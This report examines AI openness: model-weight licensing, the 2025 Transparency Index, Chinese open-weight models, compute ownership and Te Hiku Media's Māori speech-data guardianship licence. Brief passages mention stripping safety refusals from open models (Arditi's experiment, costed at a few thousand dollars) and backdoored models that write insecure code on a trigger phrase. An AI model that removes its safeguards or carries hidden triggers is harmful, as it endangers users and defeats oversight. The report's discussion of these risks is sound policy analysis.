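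Copyright would let Meta sue anyone who copied its model in breach of the licence, but if copyright doesn't cover model weights, the licence binds only people who accepted it. Suppose a company accepts the licence, adapts the model, renames it and sells it to a bank without passing on the terms. The bank then gives a copy to a contractor. Without copyright, Meta could sue the company for breaking the licence, but could not enforce the licence against the bank or the contractor, because neither accepted it.

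Meta could try to enforce other rights. Trademark law stops a rival from selling its own model under the Muse name, but it doesn't make anyone display that name. Copyright covers any code that Meta supplies with the weights, but people can run the model with independent programs such as llama.cpp. Publishing the weights ends any trade secret in them.

Even against Calder, some terms would be easier to enforce than others. If Calder owes Meta a share of its revenue, a court can calculate the loss. Meta could prove very little loss from a missing "Built with Muse" label. A breach of the acceptable use policy may do serious harm, but mostly to people who are not parties to the contract. Contract law therefore protects the developer's income better than it protects the public. A judge who followed Alsup's reasoning in X's case against Bright Data might refuse to enforce some of the terms.

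Large companies will probably comply with the licence anyway, because they have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. Cooley advises them to check a licence's limits on commercial use, redistribution and derived models before deploying anything. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. A criminal who uses the model to write phishing emails will ignore the acceptable use policy whether or not it is enforceable.

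The same weakness affects people who want to keep models open. Some software licences require anyone who distributes an improved version to share it on the same terms. If copyright does not cover model weights, that obligation would bind the first recipient but might not bind the next. Permissive licences lose much less. DeepSeek has publicly given everyone permission to use R1 freely, so it would have trouble suing someone who relied on that permission.

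### The Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured how much developers disclose. The latest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), awards one point for each of 100 disclosures. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. For example, a company gets a point for naming its five largest sources of licensed data.

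The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from stricter marking, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not, although its total score was high. Only 30% of the companies contacted submitted a report, down from 74%.

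Developers that publish weights scored higher on average. The figure for closed developers below comes from simple arithmetic on the published averages.

| Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM and AI21 Labs (open weights) | 81 |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (open weights) | 30 |
| Eight closed developers | About 35 |

IBM, which scored 95, and AI21 Labs account for open developers' whole advantage over closed ones in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The three open developers whose models people use most disclosed slightly less than the average closed developer, even though publishing weights earns a point. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that questions from customers may do more for transparency than publishing weights does.

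Closed developers scored especially badly on data and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources. OpenAI might do a little better now that EU law has made it publish summaries of its training data. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its models. The index leaves out non-profit developers, so it has no score for OLMo.

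### Investment and shared progress

The economic case for closed models is that developers need to earn back the cost of training. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, observes in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models and so depend on controlling the weights. Once a developer publishes its weights, any hosting company can sell the same model without paying to train it.

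Open developers' behaviour supports this argument. Meta released Muse Spark Open but kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Mozilla notes that in August DeepSeek raised its price for generating text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old price.

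But companies also learn from each other's releases. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) finds that Chinese labs, which publish many of their models, developed advances in design and training that are now industry standards. The finding is notable because Congress created the commission to watch for threats from China. Open models also give customers cheaper options. In early September, Mozilla calculated that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but it also reported where open models are weaker, including professional knowledge work, where closed models had a large lead.

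Mozilla also cites an estimate that open models lag closed ones by about four months. That head start gives closed developers little time to recover a very large investment. If the American accusations of distillation are right, part of the open models' progress depends on closed developers' spending, and AI might advance more slowly if all models were open.

Companies spread new techniques mostly by describing them. A closed developer could publish its methods and keep its weights private, while a developer that publishes weights without explaining how it made them shares less than it appears to. The argument that openness helps the field progress is strongest for fully open models, because other scientists can change one step in the training process and see the effect, but companies have the least commercial reason to make these models.

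### Misuse and independent safety research

Anthropic can block a customer who uses Claude to attack a hospital's computers, but nobody can block an attacker from using a model they have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) adds that export controls on such models can work only at the right points in the chain. A company can open a closed model later, but it can't undo the release.

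Safety training offers limited protection. Meta's extra training for Muse Spark Open may well stop casual misuse, but Meta recommends adding further safeguards, and Arditi's experiment shows how a determined user might remove the built-in ones. The House committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from a powerful open model costs a few thousand dollars.

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, several of whom also work on the Transparency Index, argued that critics should measure the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. By this standard, many early warnings were weak, because a model that repeats information found in a library adds little risk.

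The same standard counts against some recent releases. According to the House committee, an American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack programs on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, the developer of Mythos Preview had considered it too dangerous for general release. If the report is right, Zhipu gave the public an ability that its competitor had deliberately withheld. The committee also cites reports that a hacker who broke into several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

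Independent safety research is the best argument for taking some of this risk. Scientists outside the companies need weights to study why models deceive users, what they have memorised and how easily their safeguards fail. Researchers with their own copy don't need a company's permission, and the company can't cut off their access because it dislikes their results. Attackers could copy the method in Arditi's experiment, but defenders also learned from it not to rely on refusals alone. If only the developers had been able to run it, the public would have had to trust them to report the weakness.

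But researchers don't need the most dangerous model to study most of these questions. Arditi's team learned a great deal from models far behind the frontier. A developer with a model that can break into banks could let outside experts examine the weights in confidence, and publish them only after banks have had time to repair their systems. The delay would protect people only if no other developer released an equally capable model in the meantime, and no single developer can guarantee that while Chinese and American companies are competing.

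### Chinese models and American dependence

The House report of November 2026, by the Republican chairs of the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, makes the security argument most forcefully. The investigation began in April and examined how American companies obtain Chinese open-weight models and build them into their products, according to the Select Committee's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). It covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

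The chairs compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt and rename it, and pass it on inside another product that does not disclose the model's origin.

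The comparison is only partly convincing. A telephone network needs its supplier for repairs and updates, which gives the supplier continuing access. A downloaded model runs without any connection to China, so Beijing can't switch it off. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing new weights. American firms would then have an ageing model, but it would still work, giving them time to replace it. A company that rents a closed model is more exposed in this respect, because the provider can withdraw it.

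The danger inside the weights is more serious. A developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and the chairs warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that Chinese systems spread the Communist Party's ideology and security weaknesses even without further action by Beijing. China's embassy in London called a similar American accusation baseless, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

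Open weights make these suspicions easier to investigate. Anyone can run an open-weight Chinese model on isolated computers, compare the code it writes with that of other models and look for the source of any difference. Even with the weights, nobody has a dependable method of finding a hidden trigger, and the training data would help a great deal. But a customer who worries about hidden behaviour in a closed American model has neither the weights nor the training data.

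Washington considered banning Chinese AI models in the summer of 2026. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports that a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights, and that critics expected it to encourage monopolies. Outlook India quotes a Brookings Institution analyst who thinks a ban might also conflict with the First Amendment. Mozilla says that Washington debated the idea and decided against it.

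The worry about monopoly was reasonable. Mozilla found that the four strongest models at the start of September were closed and the next four were open. Lambert estimates that without two American releases in October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would still have been better than the best Western one. A ban in July would therefore have sent many companies to a handful of closed providers. Muse Spark Open has since given them a more credible American alternative, though under its licence large firms need Meta's agreement.

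Smalley reports that the chairs made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models of its own, and they did not conclude that openness itself is the problem. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim, which would also publicise the risks of Chinese models.

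Another recommendation, an AI "bill of materials" that lists the components in a product, could be the most useful one for the public. If a bank's chatbot runs on a renamed DeepSeek model, a researcher who knows this can download the original and test it. The same is true of an American open model, so the rule would work better if it applied to every country's models.

### Who owns the computers

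David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Nature* in 2024 that open AI largely leaves power with large technology companies. A small company can download a model, but it usually has to rent the computing capacity to run and improve it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It also builds on tools that large companies created, such as Meta's PyTorch. The large companies can profit from outsiders' improvements and cite openness to argue against regulation.

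In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, cited by 27%. Meta offers Muse Spark Open for download through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It recommends PyTorch for adapting the model, although an independent foundation now governs PyTorch.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each and fit in the combined memory of two top-end Apple desktop computers. The model uses only about 42 billion weights, or 42 gigabytes, for each token. At the 1.2 terabytes a second that Meta reports, the computers could produce at most 28 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A newspaper could afford this setup and test the model without asking anyone's permission.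 Mozilla found that the best open model on a single server scored ten points below the leader.

This reply holds for scrutiny of a model's behaviour and internal workings, but only partly for the question of power. A newspaper that can examine Meta's model still can't build a rival, and Meta decides whether there will be another open release. The newspaper also can't afford to retrain a large model to find out whether a filter like the one used to make C4 caused a bias.

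Public computing capacity could narrow that gap. A Swiss consortium trained a model called Apertus on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla, released its weights, data and training code. Governments that want independent checks on AI could give researchers time on such machines to repeat parts of a training run with one thing changed. This would cost far less than competing with the largest companies and make published training data much more useful to researchers.

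## Te Hiku Media: Māori speech data under collective control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built a speech recognition model from its community's recordings. Unlike fully open developers, it keeps the model and the recordings under its own control. It is a charity that holds the recordings on behalf of the people who made them, and it fears that open release would mainly help large foreign companies.

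### Ten days of recordings

Te Hiku began broadcasting in 1990 and belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes. Deliberate attempts to replace te reo Māori, the Māori language, with English began in the late 19th century. About 71,000 people, 1.5% of New Zealand's population, now speak te reo Māori fluently. The station interviewed elders who had grown up with the language, partly so that younger listeners could hear how they spoke. According to *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku's own account of its work, transcribing this archive by hand was so laborious that Te Hiku obtained funding in 2018 to teach computers the language.

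A speech recognition model learns from recordings paired with the correct text, and very few of these existed in Māori. Te Hiku asked volunteers to read phrases aloud. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022) reports that Te Hiku collected 310 hours of speech from roughly 2,500 people in ten days. Volunteers recorded an average of about 80 phrases, or seven minutes of speech, though one recorded 4,000 phrases. Money partly motivated the contributors, but they also trusted Te Hiku, which had promised that they would still own their audio.

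### How well the model works

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error rate of Te Hiku's model fell from 27% to 10% as Te Hiku changed the model's design and expanded the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the model is 92% accurate for te reo Māori and 82% accurate for bilingual speech.

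A lower average error rate can hide mistakes that matter to speakers. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", although the spelling stays the same. One new version of the model made fewer errors overall but sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. Staff suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had led the model to write "h" for every "h" sound. They held the version back until they had fixed the problem, partly by adding about 90 hours of volunteers' recordings from around the country. A company that looked only at the average error rate would probably have released that version.

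*Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues) compares Te Hiku's models with OpenAI's Whisper and a speech model from Meta. Te Hiku's has 120 million weights, while Whisper's large versions have 1.55 billion. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites *Time* magazine's judgement that Te Hiku outperforms the large companies. ElevenLabs, which sells speech tools, reports an error rate of 10% to 25% for its own Māori transcription in *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*. These performance results are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the test.

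One public test, FLEURS, has only four Māori speakers, two of whom Duncan's team judged to have poor pronunciation. The speakers read sentences translated from Wikipedia, and the translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Hiku's own test has 37 speakers, most of them recorded in interviews and conversation, and includes four native speakers born before 1930. As Te Hiku's models improved on those older speakers, they got worse on FLEURS, so an outsider with only the public test would have thought the models were deteriorating.

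### Why Te Hiku will neither sell nor publish the recordings

Te Hiku calls itself the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings, not their owner. As guardian, it cannot sell them, because the speakers still own them, and it has committed to returning any benefit from the data to the people it came from.

Te Hiku Media objects to open release because a large company can quickly turn free recordings into a product, while most Māori lack the money and computers to do the same. It attributes this lack of resources to colonisation and argues that by open-sourcing data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". Poor tools could also damage the language, because many Māori speakers learned it as adults and may copy a machine's mistakes.

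### What the Kaitiakitanga licence allows

Te Hiku has written several versions of its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, each for a different tool. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface that lets other software send speech to Te Hiku's models. Te Hiku grants access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values, but never gives them the training recordings or the model weights.

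*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) explains that users must first sign a binding agreement. The agreement bans surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. It also bans anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty, a condition broad enough to leave Te Hiku a lot of discretion.

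People who send their own recordings through the interface remain the guardians of those recordings. Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, processes speech on the user's phone and sends nothing unless the user chooses to share a recording. Te Hiku then becomes the guardian of that recording and may use it to improve its models or for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

The licence for the transcription tool also forbids using the tool to build Māori language models. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules against training rival models on their outputs. Te Hiku has a better reason for its rule, since it is protecting a small community's chance to develop its own technology, but the rule would stop a Māori startup as well as Google.

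### Speech collected from the web

Te Hiku can sue someone who signs the agreement and breaks it, but most of its protection comes from keeping the recordings on its own systems, a form of control that does not depend on ownership. Neither protection helps when a company gathers Māori speech from elsewhere.

OpenAI trained Whisper, which it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in te reo Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). The Māori audio was more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in ten days. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), Te Hiku's staff asked who had given companies like OpenAI the right to build models from Indigenous data and then release them openly.

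The law gives them little help. Broadcasters may hold copyright in particular recordings, but nobody can own a language, and a broadcaster would have to find out whether OpenAI had used its material before it could enforce that copyright. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples affirms their right to control their cultural heritage, but it creates no direct way to enforce that right, according to guidelines from the University of Waikato (2024).

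New Zealand's founding treaty, the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures, and the law recognises the Māori language as one of them. Because the treaty is between Māori and the Crown, Māori can invoke it against their own government but hardly against a company in California. The government can still set an example. With Te Hiku's permission, one of its labs made the Kaitiakitanga licence the default for Māori cultural content, and it embeds the terms in each image, report or video so that they don't get lost (Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*).

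### A licence with different terms for rich countries

In 2024, two law scholars worked with African dataset creators to develop the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which gives everyone access to the data but places more obligations on users in rich countries. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) explains why with a hypothetical farming project. Smallholders photograph their crops and describe them in their own language, and a foreign company uses the open dataset to build a product that the farmers then have to buy. The scholars borrow a principle from South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held in a case about blind readers that fair treatment sometimes means treating people differently.

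| | Creative Commons Attribution | Nwulite Obodo | Kaitiakitanga (speech interface) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone | Anyone | People Te Hiku approves |
| What users get | The data | The data | Answers from the model |
| What a Kenyan university owes | Credit | Credit, and sharing adaptations on the same terms | A signed promise to avoid banned uses |
| What a US company owes | Credit | The same as the university, plus a benefit the community chooses | The same as the university |

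The benefit can be money, access to computers or an equal role in the project, and the company must provide it before using the data. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, found the licence in use for one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million Kenyans speak. Contributors chose the licence themselves after workshops.

One problem is that the licence's terms depend on whether the World Bank classes a country as high-income, so Chinese AI companies get the easier terms. Lelapa, a research lab, wrote a variant, the Esethu licence, that separates Africa from the rest of the world instead. Okorie and Omino also write that African users may sell products made from the data only outside Africa and other developing countries, which would stop a Nairobi startup from selling a Dholuo app at home. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence. This uncertainty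 alone could discourage the local companies that the licence is supposed to help.

These terms are harder to enforce than Te Hiku's because the data is public. Okorie and Omino admit that communities may be unable to trace people who break the terms, and want governments to set a standard for all AI developers. The duty to share adaptations may not apply to a trained model unless courts decide that its weights are an adaptation of the data.

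### The CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance meant the principles to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds the questions of who benefits from the data and who controls it. A library could satisfy both sets of principles by listing recordings in a public catalogue while a tribe decides who may hear them.

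The CARE principles are voluntary, so a company that ignores them faces no penalty. They are also too general for anyone to use them to decide between the two licences. Te Hiku's licence gives more weight to authority to control, while the Nwulite Obodo licence gives more weight to collective benefit.

A related set of Māori principles requires free, prior and informed consent, and stronger governance where consent is less well defined (*Respectful Handling of Data*). Te Hiku's archive needs such a rule because elders who gave radio interviews in the 1990s could not have agreed to their recordings being used to train a speech model, and many have since died.

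### Viljoen's argument for collective decisions

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argues that companies collect data mainly to learn about groups. Data from one person lets them predict or influence similar people, including those who never shared any data.

Suppose a fluent speaker of Māori sells a company 50 hours of recordings, which it uses to build software that monitors phone calls in the language. She agreed to the sale, but she can't consent on behalf of everyone on those calls. Giving each of them control over their own recordings wouldn't help, because the company doesn't need their recordings to build the software.

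Viljoen therefore considers two common proposals incomplete: giving individuals more control over their data and paying them for it. In her view, data collection is unjust when it creates or deepens inequality between groups, even if it invades nobody's privacy. She wants democratic institutions to decide which data to collect and for what purpose. They could approve collection that benefits the public, so her theory isn't simply a case for secrecy.

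Te Hiku puts part of this into practice. Its ban on surveillance protects speakers who never recorded a phrase, and its staff rejected a model that failed on a regional accent. Pistor's proposed data trust has a similar aim. However, Te Hiku has no legal power over companies that collect Māori speech elsewhere, and both scholars' proposals would need to address that.

### Who speaks for the group?

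In 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that led to Te Hiku's digital work. Te Hiku's trustees represent the five tribes. But 84% of the tribes' members live outside the Far North, the volunteers' recordings came from around the country, and about 190,000 people can hold a conversation in te reo. Te Hiku cannot claim to speak for all these people, and Duncan's team acknowledges that its test favours the Far North's variety of the language.

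A University of Waikato project takes a different approach to authority over a synthetic Māori voice. Te Taka Keegan, who works on Māori language technology there, thinks guardianship of the voice should not rest with the university, and in 2026 he was discussing it with three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. Tribal guardianship would put decisions closer to the people whose dialect the model reproduces, but a developer who wanted one tool for the whole country might then have to negotiate with many guardians.

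Some Māori also disagree about the legal model. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data sovereignty, complains that the debate has relied on Eurocentric ideas of Māori society and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's licence.

Individuals can also disagree with their group. Te Hiku promises that speakers still own their audio, which gives them some protection, but removing one voice from a trained model is very difficult. Te Hiku calls its licence a "living" document that it will change over time. Contributors who agreed to one version would be more secure if Te Hiku had to consult them before any major change.

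### Can outsiders examine the guardian?

Te Hiku does not publish its recordings, its model or the test it uses to measure the model's accuracy. Duncan's team says the test is primarily for the language community and that researchers working on Māori speech recognition contact Te Hiku to collaborate. Their paper describes how they chose the speakers and checked the transcripts, so a critic can question the method but not repeat the measurement. The bans on data mining and on building speech collections could also obstruct any independent study that Te Hiku had not approved.

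Secrecy does less harm here than in Loomis's case, because a transcription tool isn't used in sentencing. Speakers can also test it by talking to it. But Te Hiku receives public money, including a seven-year grant from 2020 (RNZ). When that ends, the government could make an outside check a condition of new funding. Māori language experts from another region could run the test in confidence and publish the error rates for each dialect without releasing any recordings.

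### Does exclusion delay useful tools?

If Te Hiku gave its recordings to every developer, captions and voice assistants in te reo might improve sooner. A deaf person who wants captions on a Māori programme may not care who made the software. Restricting access has also delayed public use of Keegan's voice model, which he has not released while he talks to the tribes. The model runs on computing power that a Wellington company, Catalyst IT, donated for one year.

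Te Hiku's record weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. It built the first speech recogniser for te reo, although larger companies had more money and engineers. Large companies have also entered the field without Te Hiku's recordings, so Māori speakers still have a choice even though Te Hiku withholds them. Outsiders may most lack people who can hear the mistakes. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said that global technology companies accept a much lower standard of pronunciation than his organisation does.

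The delay is hardest on small developers and on other Indigenous communities that want to learn from Te Hiku. Te Hiku gives priority to requests from Indigenous groups but says its team is too small to answer everyone (Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022)). It could shorten the wait by publishing clear criteria and a deadline for replies. It also links to a guide for communities that want to write their own guardianship licences, so they can start without its permission.
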